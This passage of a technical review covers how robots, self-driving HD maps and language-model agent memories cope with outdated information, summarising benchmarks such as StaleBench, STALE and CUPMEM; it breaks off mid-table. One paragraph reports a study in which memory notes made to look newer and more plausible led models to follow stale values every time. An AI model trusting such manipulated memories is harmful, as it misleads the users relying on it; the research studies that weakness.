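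In *Chamelion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to find changes while the robot drives. Real training examples are scarce because someone has to align scans from different dates and mark every difference by hand, so they create artificial changes by inserting pieces of one scene into another. The trained network worked at real construction sites and in offices. *MTD-Map* (2026) argues that methods of this kind compare one session with the next, which captures the result of a change but not the process that led to it. A robot needs some record of that process to predict how soon a place will change again.

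### Where the rate of change comes from

Everything the persistence filter concludes about an unseen object depends on the assumed rate. The obvious way to set it is by type of object, but two objects of the same type can behave very differently. Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas (2026), in *PreSIST*, give the example of a car at a traffic light and a car in a parking space. They show a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, the object and its surroundings. The model estimates the times by which a quarter and three quarters of comparable objects would have left. Two such times are enough to fix a survival curve of the form

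S(t) = exp[−(t/s)<sup>k</sup>]

where *s* sets the timescale and *k* determines whether the risk of leaving rises or falls with time. For a parked car, the model's answers were 1 hour and 6 hours. These give *k* = 0.88 and *s* = 4.1 hours, so the car has an 8% chance of still being there after 12 hours. For a car in a driving lane, the answers were 0.4 and 20 seconds. A table of typical stays by type of object gave 1 and 8 hours for both cars.

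A faster image-only network was trained on the model's answers. On video from a university campus, kitchens and city streets, its probabilities had an average error of 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.36 to 0.42 for the lookup table. These estimates also helped the robot work out its position in a grocery store where the stock kept changing. When it ignored every map point whose estimated chance of survival had fallen below 0.25, its position error over the next five days dropped from 13.1 to 11.2 cm, and it found its position in half the time.

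HiPer, a system by Canh and colleagues, finds the 30 training objects most similar to a new one in appearance and size, and uses how long those stayed in place to estimate the rate at which the new object moves. It then adjusts the estimate using the object's own record, which it keeps when the object moves. In one of their illustrations, two mugs start with an expected stay of two days, which gives each a 0.61 chance of staying another day. This initial estimate has the same weight as 32 days of observation. After 30 more days, the chance has risen to about 0.80 for a mug that never moved and fallen to about 0.56 for one that moved every second day. With a fixed rate, it would still be 0.61 for both.

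They compared the methods on 120 simulated household sequences held out from training, each with eight visits. They scored each method by *log loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. The second column of numbers shows the results after they rescaled each method's probabilities to match the outcomes on separate data.

| Method | Log loss | Log loss after rescaling |
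|---|---|---|
| Map that never forgets | 2.470 | 0.344 |
| POCD score | 0.402 | 0.326 |
| ELite score | 0.365 | 0.341 |
| Persistence filter with one rate for all objects | 0.341 | 0.318 |
| HiPer | 0.265 | 0.260 |

The log loss of 2.470 exaggerates how poorly the map that never forgets performs. That map predicts with certainty that every object will stay, and it was wrong 17.9% of the time. A certain but wrong prediction has an infinite log loss, so the calculation must cap it. Assigning a probability of one in a million to the outcomes the map ruled out reproduces the 2.470. After rescaling, which here gives every object the same realistic probability, the gap in log loss between this map and HiPer shrinks to 0.084.

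HiPer ranked objects better than the one-rate filter did, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.79 for separating objects that stay from those that leave. But the two did about equally well at removing objects from the map. The tests also gave every method perfect tracking of objects within each visit, which no real robot has. On 47 real indoor environments, HiPer had a lower log loss than the one-rate filter (0.310 against 0.377), but only 23 objects in the whole set left their places.

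### When the rate itself is wrong

Canh and colleagues also tried a small real dataset of 26 robot visits to five rooms, where people rearranged the objects between nearly every pair of visits. HiPer had learned in simulation that such objects stay for weeks. With those learned rates, its log loss was 1.528, worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by predicting 50% for every object. The researchers then relearned the rates and retuned all the methods, using the other four rooms to prepare for each one. The one-rate filter scored 0.427 and HiPer 0.498, and the filter did better in four of the five rooms. Five rooms are too few to settle which method is better (*p* = 0.125), but HiPer clearly failed before retuning.

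Those rates were wrong for these rooms from the start, so they had not gone stale. But a correct rate can go stale, for instance when a quiet household gets a toddler. The filter therefore has a second model, of how fast things change, which can be out of date even if every object is still in its place. If the average stay falls from 10 days to 2, a mug last seen a week ago has a 0.03 probability of still being there, but the old rate gives 0.50. After a new sighting, the two rates give nearly the same estimate, 0.96 and 0.999. A stale rate therefore mainly distorts the estimates for objects out of view, which depend on the rate alone.

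A robot can check the rate by comparing the number of disappearances it expected with the number it found. HiPer has an optional layer that multiplies every object's rate by

(α + found) / (α + expected)

where α sets how much evidence it takes to move the multiplier away from 1. On the five rooms, this reduced the log loss from 1.528 to 1.277, which is still worse than 50% for everything. One likely weakness is that the counts never expire. Suppose α is 10 and the robot has expected 200 disappearances over a quiet year and found 200. Objects then start to move three times as often, and over the next month it expects 10 disappearances and finds 30. The multiplier rises only to 1.09, although it should be 3. The quiet year hides the change just as 900 old readings hid the moved wall, and a CUSUM on the monthly difference would probably notice much sooner.

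### Deleting too early or keeping too long

The robot eventually has to use a probability to decide whether an object stays on the map. HiPer removes an object when its persistence falls below a threshold, and Canh and colleagues varied that threshold on the simulated sequences they had set aside for tuning.

| Removal threshold | Rate of premature removals | Rate of stale entries |
|---|---|---|
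| 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.137 |
| 0.3 | 0.081 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.955 | 0.000 |

They chose 0.5 because it gives the lowest average of the two rates. That treats both errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose a robot fetches things in a house. If the map still shows a mug that has gone, the robot wastes a 10-minute trip. If the robot has deleted a mug that is still there, it spends 40 minutes searching. It should delete the mug only when the expected cost of deletion is lower:

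40 × persistence < 10 × (1 − persistence)

The threshold is therefore 0.2. A robot that uses the mug as a landmark to locate itself might choose a higher threshold, because a bad landmark can do more harm than a missing one.

The threshold also determines how much evidence a deletion requires. In the first example, with a threshold of 0.2, the robot deletes the mug after a week away and a single miss, or after 16 days without looking. With a threshold of 0.05, it deletes the mug only after a second miss, or after 30 days without looking. A rule that forbids deletion without a look, like that of Bogenberger and colleagues, prevents deletions based on time alone but may keep objects that are gone. When Canh and colleagues replayed this form of the POCD score with one piece of evidence per visit, it never removed anything, because a single miss did not push the score below the threshold.

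### Going back to check

A quick second look is often better than either choice. After the week away and one miss, deleting the mug loses 0.165 × 40 = 6.6 minutes on average. If another look from a different angle takes one minute, and the robot deletes the mug only after a second miss, the average loss falls to 2.3 minutes, including the look. The robot cannot count on getting such looks by accident. In the 47 real environments, an object had left its place on 46 occasions, and the later scan covered the empty spot on only 7 of them.

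Bogenberger and colleagues send the robot to places where an object's presence is uncertain. Each object adds to a priority map of the building, from which the robot picks its next destinations. An object's weight on the map is highest when its stationarity score is about 0.44 and falls towards zero at both ends of the scale, so the robot spends little time on objects that have almost certainly stayed or almost certainly gone. As the score drops, the object's patch on the map spreads out, because the object could have moved further. Like the bonus for long-untried moves in Sutton's maze, the priority depends on the time since the last look, but it also depends on how readily each object moves.

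In real offices, the robot found 95% of the changes on average and was over 29% more efficient than robots that wandered at random or patrolled a grid. The efficiency gain came from the larger test area, two rooms joined by a hallway, where it passed quickly through the hallway to reach places with more changes. In a single office, all three strategies did about equally well.

A robot can sometimes check its map without making a special trip. Qian, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators*, use a robot with a camera on its arm, which can look around corners while the base keeps driving. The controller gives priority to the route and uses the arm's spare freedom of movement to point the camera at uncertain regions near the path ahead. If the visible edge of a cabinet doesn't match the map, for example, the robot has reason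 to check the rest of the cabinet. The choice of view also depends on how much evidence supports each score. An expected stationarity of 0.5 may reflect a hundred conflicting observations or none, and a new look usually changes the estimate far more when there were none. In real rooms, aiming the camera this way reduced the map's uncertainty along the route and the risk of collision, compared with not aiming it. Those measurements come from scenes in which nothing moved, and the runs with moved objects were demonstrations.

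## Checking a supplied road map against the sensors

A robot that builds its own map and tracks each object's persistence can also correct that map. Many self-driving cars instead rely on a *high-definition (HD) map* that a company surveyed and labelled beforehand. It records lane boundaries and centrelines, crossings, signs, poles and traffic lights, along with the colour and type of each painted line. Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* that the industry expects an accuracy of 10 to 20 centimetres.

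With such a map, a car can locate itself to within a few centimetres and plan for road its sensors can't reach, either over 200 metres ahead or around a corner. The map can also confine the car to a set of legal "rails" and make it follow local driving laws, as *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) describes. A planner built this way treats the mapped lanes as certain instead of weighing the map against the camera, like an agent with a prior of exactly 1, which no evidence can change. If the city has turned three lanes into two since the map was made, the car may plan along a lane that no longer exists.

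*Automatic Verification of High Precision Maps for Highly Automated Driving*, a project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, notes that the more detail a map records, the faster it goes out of date. *Online Map Validation for Autonomous Driving*, a paper by Fabris, Drost and colleagues from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, describes validating the map before the car uses it as critical.

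### Two ways to compare a map with the road

Pannen and colleagues published one of the first methods in 2019. As Lambert and Hays describe it, the car runs two particle filters at once. A *particle filter* keeps many guesses about the car's position, moves them according to the car's measured motion, and favours those that best fit the latest measurement. One filter uses satellite positioning. The other instead uses the lane lines and road edges that the camera detects, and it can work out a position from these only by matching them to the map.

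If the map is right, the two clouds should settle in about the same place. If workers have moved the lanes two metres to the left, the second filter matches the new lines on the road to the old ones on the map and places the car about two metres from its satellite position. If no position fits, the filter's innovations (the differences between predicted and actual measurements) grow instead. Several simple classifiers, each weak on its own, together use the two clouds and the innovations to estimate whether the map has changed.

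Small changes are hard to find this way. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite positions as accurate only to within metres, so a half-metre shift in a lane would be lost in the error. Repainting a line from dashed to solid would not move either cloud. *Boosted Classifiers on 1D Signals* (Hasberg, Stiller and colleagues, 2021) warns that a car's position estimate quickly fails on an outdated map. Its method starts from a very rough position, aligns separate groups of map features with the sensor data, and checks the groups against one another.

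In the other approach, Lambert and Hays draw the mapped lanes and crossings as they should appear in the front camera's image, stack this drawing on the actual image, and train a neural network to detect whether the two match. They also tried a bird's-eye view, which combines 70 images from seven cameras into one picture of the ground around the car.

*Diff-Net* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Baidu, does something similar for traffic lights. One network extracts features from the camera image and another from the drawn map. The program computes the difference between the two sets of features and marks each light as correct, missing from the map or no longer there. On 44 clips of real changes, it chose the right category 81% of the time, or 72.5% without information from earlier frames. A method that detects the lights first and then compares them with the map got 56%. Every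 clip contained a change, so the test gives little idea of how often the program would raise false alarms on ordinary roads.

### Accuracy on real changes

*Trust, but Verify* is also the name of the first public dataset of real map changes. It contains 1,043 drives in six North American cities, averaging 54 seconds each, and over 200 of them include a place where the road no longer matched the map. Lambert and Hays included only lasting changes to lanes and pedestrian crossings. They left temporary changes such as roadworks, which are far more common, to the software that detects cones and barriers.

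One study measured how often maps change by dividing cities into tiles 30 metres square. Over five months, about 7 in every 1,000 tiles changed in Pittsburgh, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Austin and Palo Alto. The probability that a car meets a changed tile at any given time was about 5.5 in 100,000. This is much lower than the five-month rates, presumably because a tile that changes in the fourth month was still correct for the first three, and because someone eventually updates the map. If each tile the car crosses counts as one encounter, the car meets a changed tile about every 540 km of city driving.

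Because real changes are rare, Lambert and Hays kept them for testing and trained their networks on artificial ones, such as a crossing deleted from an accurate map. They report the average of a network's accuracy on changed frames and its accuracy on unchanged frames, so guessing scores 50%.

| What the network receives | Artificial changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera view and map | 84% | 73% |
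| Bird's-eye view and map | 91% | 67% |
| Map only, drawn from the front | 84% | 54% |
| Map only, drawn from above | 89% | 58% |

The best network recognised 72% of the changed frames and 74% of the unchanged ones. The last two rows help explain why accuracy dropped on real changes. A network with no view of the road did about as well on artificial changes as one with a view, because it could recognise an edited map by its oddities, such as an asymmetric layout of crossings. An outdated map has no such oddities, since it was correct when someone drew it. Lambert and Hays concluded that their models were still far from accurate enough to use in a car.

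In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) edited maps by hand so that the training changes would resemble real ones. A network trained on scripted edits lost 36 points of accuracy when tested on real changes, while one trained on the hand-made edits lost only 3.5. That makes tests on edited maps much more trustworthy, but the networks' mean accuracy was still only between 64% and 71%, depending on how finely they classified the changes.

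Du and colleagues tested only added and removed crossings. Their system scored 57.4% on real changes, compared with 54.1% for Lambert and Hays's original method. The tests differ too much to rank these systems, but none of the 2025 scores is above the 73% from 2021. In September 2025, *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* still described reliably detecting every local change as an open problem.

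### What one alarm is worth

Even a far better detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of changed tiles and raises a false alarm on 1% of unchanged ones. Among a million tiles, about 55 have changed. The detector would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 0.5% of its alarms would be right. The car would get a false alarm about every 3 km, which is far too often to stop for each one.

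More alarms about the same tile help if they are independent. Each one multiplies the odds of a change by 0.99/0.01 = 99, so two bring the probability to 35% and three to 98%. The table compares this with two less favourable cases. In the middle column, the alarms come from one car, and each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The last column uses the accuracy of Lambert and Hays's best network and assumes that each pass produces one independent result.

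| Alarms in a row | 99% detector, independent alarms | 99% detector, one car | Lambert and Hays's network, independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 35% | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 98% | 2.1% | 0.12% |

In the last column, each alarm multiplies the odds of a change by only 0.72/0.26 = 2.8, so it would take ten alarms in a row to make a change more likely than not. The network would also miss the change on about a quarter of passes, and each miss would lower the odds. Reaching a 98% probability of a change would then take about 30 independent passes on average.

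### Why reports from many cars help

The middle column is the realistic one for a single car, because the cause of a first false alarm will probably still be present in the next frame. That frame shows the same stretch of road in the same light, through the same camera and perhaps the same dirty lens. If the car's position estimate is off by a metre, every lane on the map will appear to have moved, and a hundred alarms in a row may all come from that one error. Under the table's assumption, a second alarm only doubles the odds that the map is out of date.

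An alarm from another car the next morning is much closer to independent evidence, because that car has a different camera, a new position estimate and different light, and the lorry that was hiding a lane line has probably gone. A fleet operator can therefore divide the map into short stretches of road, combine the change scores from every car on each stretch, and order an update when the combined score passes a threshold. The vehicles need not be driverless. *Towards HD Map Updates with Crosswalk Change Detection from Vehicle-Mounted Cameras* explores using a computer on a commercial bus in Pittsburgh to analyse live data.

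However, the cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so they share its weaknesses. Suppose that one tile in 1,000 contains something that the network always mistakes for a change, such as a strip of tar that looks like a lane line. These tiles outnumber the changed ones by 18 to 1, so even if every passing car reports a change, the probability that the tile has changed never rises above about 5%. The operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as a person's review of the images, and should record the result so that nobody has to review the same tar strip again.

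Fleet reports also help redraw the map after a change. Wijaya and colleagues point out that specialised survey vehicles are too few and too expensive to keep maps current, while data from ordinary cars is plentiful but often poor. Du and colleagues deal with the poor data by having each car estimate how uncertain it is about every point it maps. A cloud service then combines the drives, giving more weight to the more certain observations. In a test on straight roads that used only six clips, the resulting map scored 57.6 out of 100 on the third pass, compared with 50.7 without the uncertainty estimates.

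### Old maps as hints

A car can also redraw the road from its sensors as it drives (*online mapping*), using the old map as a hint. *M3TR* (2024) explains that a map goes out of date piece by piece, so most of an old map is still useful. *Mind the map!* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a neural network each line of the old map as a starting guess, and the network refines it using the camera images.

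Sun and colleagues measured the results by mean average precision, a score that rises when a network draws real lines and crossings close to their true positions and falls when it draws false ones. A network using only cameras scored 61.4 out of 100, and adding an outdated map raised this to 85.9. But they created the outdated maps themselves, by deleting half the crossings and lane dividers, adding some false crossings and slightly warping the result. The road edges stayed almost intact, and a network that used only the old map already scored 73.3.

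Real changes are a harder test than artificial ones. In *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave networks the 2020 maps of the self-driving company Nuro and compared their output with its 2023 maps, in 1,240 scenes where something had changed. A network trained only with correct maps learned to copy the supplied map and ignore the sensors, yet it scored 82 because most of each scene was still the same. The best network, trained with deliberately damaged maps, scored 86, compared with 99 on artificial changes. It handled altered kerbs and driveways well, but it reverted to the old map where the city had added medians or built a new road.

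An overall score can hide this failure, since most of a network's score comes from leaving correct lines alone. When Wild and colleagues scored unchanged and changed elements separately, their networks reached 79 on the unchanged ones but only 10 to 15 on the changed ones, where they also had to recognise that the element had changed. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng, 2025) trains one network both with and without the map to try to make the network less dependent on it.

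### Driving without an HD map

If a network can map the road as the car drives, the car might not need an HD map. That would save the cost of surveying and labelling every street, and the car would have no stored lanes to go out of date. Lambert and Hays note that change detection is so difficult that several researchers doubt whether HD maps are viable in the long run.

Without the supplied map, though, the car would have no information about the road beyond what its sensors can detect. It could not map a lane hidden behind a lorry or around a corner, and Bateman and colleagues report that most online mapping becomes less accurate with distance. They consider it difficult to map far enough ahead for driverless operation, except on motorways and simple roads. The car would also lose a check on its cameras, because a correct map can reveal that they have misread a lane.

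In practice, the choice is often between a more detailed map and a less detailed one. Sun and colleagues observe that even "map-free" systems tend to use ordinary satnav maps. These have no lane lines to go out of date, but a car following one can still drive the wrong way down a street that has recently become one-way.

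## Language-model agents with outdated memories and knowledge

A language-model agent relies on text from several sources, which go out of date at different speeds. Suppose an assistant is booking a trip. Its training data included which airlines fly to Denver, it has a note from the spring that the user lives in Seattle, and it read ten minutes ago that seat 14C was free. Since then, an airline may have dropped the route, the user may have moved, and another passenger may have taken the seat.

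The seat is the easiest of these to check, because the airline's database holds the current answer and the assistant can look again. No such database exists for the user's address, so the assistant depends on what the user mentions. The knowledge from training comes with no date or source.

### Records read earlier in a task

An *expiry time* limits how long an agent may rely on something it has read. The software stores each record with the time of reading and a permitted age, and reads the record again once it is older than that. If such records change at a constant rate λ, as objects do in the simplest persistence filter, a copy of age Δ is out of date with probability 1 − e<sup>−λΔ</sup>. To keep this probability below p, the permitted age must be at most

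−ln(1 − p) / λ

If a seat's status changes once an hour on average and the agent accepts a 5% risk that its copy is out of date, it can use the copy for about 3 minutes before checking again. An expiry time doesn't help the agent notice a change that happens sooner, and it makes the agent recheck many facts that haven't changed.

A *version check* detects whether a record has changed since the agent read it, just before the agent acts on its copy. The database gives each record a version number and raises it with every change. For a file, a short code computed from the contents does the same job. If the assistant read the seat map at version 41, its booking request includes the condition that the version must still be 41. If another booking has raised it to 42, the database rejects the request, and the assistant has to read the seat map again and reconsider. The database must compare the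 versions and write the booking in one indivisible step, because if the assistant checked the version first and sent the booking afterwards, someone else could take the seat in between.

A version check has no threshold to tune and detects every recorded change in the records it covers. But it also reacts to harmless changes, such as a corrected spelling. It covers only the records that the agent lists, so an assistant that chose a flight because of a visa rule must also check that rule's version. It compares the agent's copy with the database rather than with the world, so an outdated entry will pass if nobody has updated the database. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be made conditional on a version check.

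Rereading a record creates another problem for a language model, because the first reading usually stays in the conversation and the model then has both versions in its context.

### Old and new versions side by side

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how much an obsolete version of a fact lowers a model's accuracy. They gave the model four numbered statements and a question, and told it that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one about the same fact. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, both answered all 74 questions correctly when given the latest version and three unrelated statements. When the obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 errors across the two models gave the obsolete value.

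Qwen2.5-7B did worse when given more text. It answered 45 of 100 questions correctly when a search supplied about four statements, but 32 when the search supplied about 34, even though the latest version was always among them.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests agent memory with real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. Many agent memories store every statement and search by similarity to the question. Similarity gives no reason to rank the newer statement first, since both name Sagan and a team. On 468 of these facts, this kind of search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. The table shows how often each of four methods ranked the current version first, and how often two models then answered correctly from the top five statements.

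| What the memory supplies | Current version first | qwen2.5:14b, no dates | qwen2.5:14b, with years | glm-4.6, no dates | glm-4.6, with years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar statements | 46% | 56% | 96% | 61% | 96% |
| The same, with the top two sorted by date | 93% | 33% | 96% | 68% | 94% |
| Stored versions of the right fact, newest first | 99% | 33% | 98% | 68% | 96% |
| Latest version, with older ones deleted | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

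Sorting by date doubled the share of searches with the current version on top, but it lowered qwen2.5:14b's accuracy by 23 points. When Murshed reversed the order of the statements, sorting raised that model's accuracy by 14 points, so the model seems more likely to use statements further down the list. The last two methods put the same statement first for every question and differ only in what follows it. Deleting the older versions raised accuracy by 66 points for one model and 30 for the other.

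Writing the year beside each statement removed nearly all of the difference. This is the simplest remedy in the study, but it depends on correct dates. In September, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested what happens when the dates are wrong in *The Memory Trust Gap*. They gave four Qwen3 models a current value from an authoritative source and a stored note with an old value. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain stale note, while the smallest, with 0.6 billion, followed it 19% of the time. When the researchers made the note look more recent and more plausible in several ways, the largest model followed it every time and the smallest 63% of the time. Dating the note just one day later than the current value was enough to produce most of the largest model's reliance on it. The larger models read dates more accurately, which here made them easier to mislead.

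A memory system can accidentally make an old fact look recent. If it summarises a March conversation in September and dates the summary September, an address the user gave in March will look as if it were given in September. Recording when the user stated each fact, as well as when the system last wrote it down, would avoid this.

An agent can also fail to use a correct memory. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents using software tools acted on the latest value in only 30 of the 55 hard episodes where the search had found it.

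### Changes that the user never announces

In all these tests, the new statement openly contradicts the old one. People rarely update an assistant so directly. A user who once asked for cycling gear for the daily commute may later say they broke a leg, without mentioning the bike. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an *implicit conflict*, in which a later remark invalidates an earlier fact without explicitly contradicting it. Their benchmark, published in May, has 400 such scenarios, each placed in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens (roughly 110,000 words).

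In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the change has to carry over from one attribute to another, as from the broken leg to the commute. Chao and colleagues asked three kinds of question about each scenario:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still commutes by bike.
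- A question with a false premise takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- A practical request mentions neither fact but depends on the new one, such as a request for this week's commute plan.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in May 2026. The first figure in each pair is for changes to the same attribute and the second for changes that have to carry over.

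| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

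Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested without a separate memory system, recognised 92% of the simpler outdated facts when asked directly, but resisted only 30% of the questions that presupposed them. It could therefore work out that a fact was out of date, but often only when the question drew attention to it. In September, Hu and Ramachandran still cited 55.2% as the best model's score. The newest models tested date from March 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about what current models can do.

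The benchmark also treats some conclusions as more certain than they are. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later reports that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The benchmark's correct answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but someone on a long visit to Arizona could report the same thing. Premises that the benchmark counts as false can be uncertain too. If a user breaks a leg in May and says in October that they cycle every day, the later remark is newer evidence, and the leg may have healed. An assistant that knows when the user made each remark could weigh the two or ask the user.

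LightMem, an existing memory system, found the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions with a false premise, but still answered 99% of those wrongly. The problem began when it stored the new remark. In 60.5% of cases, the three entries it recalled at that moment included the related old memory, but it marked only 3.3% of those old memories for an update. Both versions then stayed in the store, and the search usually ranked the old one first for questions with a false premise.

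### Settling conflicts when a memory is written

CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, tries to resolve the conflict before anyone asks a question. A language model extracts possible changes in the user's circumstances from each new conversation. The program then searches for old memories that these changes could affect, including memories in other categories. After a leg injury, for example, it checks memories about the user's commute. For each old memory, the language model decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. When a question comes, the assistant treats only active memories as current. If the question presupposes a stale memory, the assistant rejects the premise.

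With GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Nearly all of its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from questions with false premises. On practical requests, it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini's 71% and 55%, so marking a memory as stale did not ensure that the assistant would plan around the change. Chao and colleagues did not report how CUPMEM performs with a stronger model.

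The same researchers built both the benchmark and the method, CUPMEM. They fixed CUPMEM's categories before the evaluation and kept them separate from the topics used to generate the scenarios, which reduces the risk of fitting one to the other. But they designed CUPMEM to correct the failures that this benchmark measures, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The closest thing to a replication comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*. Their system modelled on CUPMEM correctly answered only 43% of questions with an outdated premise, far below the 75% to 78% that Chao and colleagues report. This is not a failed replication, because the imitation left out the search for indirectly affected memories and the questions came from a different benchmark.

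Wang and colleagues' PACMI method records which memories depend on which others. Suppose an agent has noted that a hotel has rooms, concluded that the hotel suits the trip, and planned a booking. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, PACMI marks the first note as superseded, then follows the recorded links to mark the conclusion as needing a check and the plan as a historical record. An unrelated note about a similar hotel stays active, though a search by similarity might have confused the two.

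On 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. The whole gain came from questions with outdated premises, where PACMI scored 97% and the alternative scored 71%. However, Wang and colleagues supplied the dependency links by hand, and each case had only six old memories. Following the links improved the labels on the memories but had no clear effect on the answers. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

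A separate check for outdated premises, run each time someone asked a question, mattered much more, since accuracy fell from 99% to 83% without it. This suggests that settling conflicts when a memory is written may not be enough. The check is also the main source of extra computation. PACMI made 400 extra calls to a language model over the whole test, while the best alternative made 100. An agent that updates its memory often but answers few questions would make few of these calls, while an assistant that answers many questions might run the check only when the search returns a memory that is no longer active.

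Overwriting an old memory takes fewer resources but loses history. One system that did this answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it no longer had the earlier values. If the user asks which doctor they saw in Seattle, the assistant needs the old address. *TEPA* (2026) deactivates a memory once newer conflicting evidence supersedes it.

### What existing memory systems do with updates

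Before a system can retire an old memory, it has to recognise that a new statement concerns the same fact. Murshed shows that this step can fail when names are shortened. When every statement used a person's full name, a program that matched exact names put the current fact first 97% of the time. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, this fell to 17%. A program that compared whole sentences for similarity fell from 86% to 51%. Matching the letters of the names approximately, both when storing a statement and when reading the question, still put the current fact first 83% of the time.

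Murshed also ran three memory systems in current use, together with a reconstruction of ERASE, a published method that edits stored facts as new ones arrive. Each went wrong in its own way on a sample of 150 facts:

- Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. Respecting them raised the accuracy of the answers from 59% to 89%.
- Mem0 had a step for updating old memories in an earlier release, but the later release that Murshed tested no longer used it when storing facts. Answers were 72% correct with the earlier release and 63% with the later one.
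- LangMem updated its memories, but with glm-4.6 making the decisions it merged old and new values into short histories. Answers from these were 61% correct, compared with 83% when the smaller qwen2.5:14b made the decisions.
- ERASE led to 98% correct answers when glm-4.6 made the decisions. With qwen2.5:14b, it also deleted facts about people whom the new statement did not mention, and for 13% of the facts no version turned up in the search results.

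The tests used one model to answer all the questions, and software like this changes quickly, so the ranking may not last. The Graphiti result still shows why a developer should test the final answers as well as the stored records. Its database was mostly right about which facts had expired, but that information did not reach the model.

### Knowledge fixed at training

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The model always runs after that date. If a developer takes a year to finish and release a model and people then use it for another year, its knowledge is one to two years old during that use. A model that can't check the date should therefore guess that the present is well after its cutoff. The replies from Gemini 3 instead placed the present at about the end of its training data.

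A model may also place its own cutoff too early. People keep writing about any given month for years, so when the training data is collected, less has been written about the last months before the cutoff than eventually will be. The simplest remedy for date errors is for the application to put the current date in the prompt, though a model can still dismiss the date as fictional, as Gemini 3 did with the evidence it was given.

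A model that knows the date can work out how old its knowledge is, but not which facts have changed. To judge which are likely to have changed, it would need something like a robot's estimate of persistence. The facts in StaleBench had an average of 2.1 different values over eleven years, which implies about 0.11 changes per year. At that rate, the chance that a fact is still true after two years is e<sup>−0.22</sup>, or 80%. Murshed selected facts that had changed at least once, so facts in general should last longer. But some kinds of fact change much faster than others, so a model has good reason to search before naming a football team's coach but not before giving the boiling point of water.

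A search can then return text that conflicts with what the model learned in training. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, gave models documents with altered facts, such as drug doses and sports records. The models often adopted the wrong value even when they had answered correctly without the document. They did so less often when the altered value was further from the true one or when they were more confident in their original answer.

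That pattern protects a model against absurd errors in documents, but it causes problems when the world has changed. This is another case of prior-data conflict, because a real but surprising change is just as implausible as a mistake, given what the model learned in training.

Training knowledge may also explain part of the damage that Poikarayil and colleagues measured. Their updates were invented, and the obsolete values often matched the real world. For example, one pair of statements first names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is correct, and then names Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be following the old statement, its training, or both. This could be why numbered statements and an explicit rule didn't prevent the errors in their test, while adding years to real facts worked so well in StaleBench. The studies also used different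 models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Repeating the test with invented people, whom a model can't know about from training, would help separate the effect of the old statement from the effect of training.

### Noticing that the rules have changed

Some changes are not recorded in any document, so an agent can discover them only through its own actions. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. The agent first explores a world with no goal or reward, and can reset it to its starting state at any time. In the change-detection task, it then enters a copy of the world in which one rule changes at some point. It has to report the change and identify the first step that the old rules could not have produced. Two other tasks ask it to predict hidden parts of the grid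 and to plan a route to a target arrangement.

The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, and later added Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026. The table gives each model's average score and the number of worlds it explored without a reset.

| Model | Change detection | Prediction | Planning | Worlds without a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 3 |
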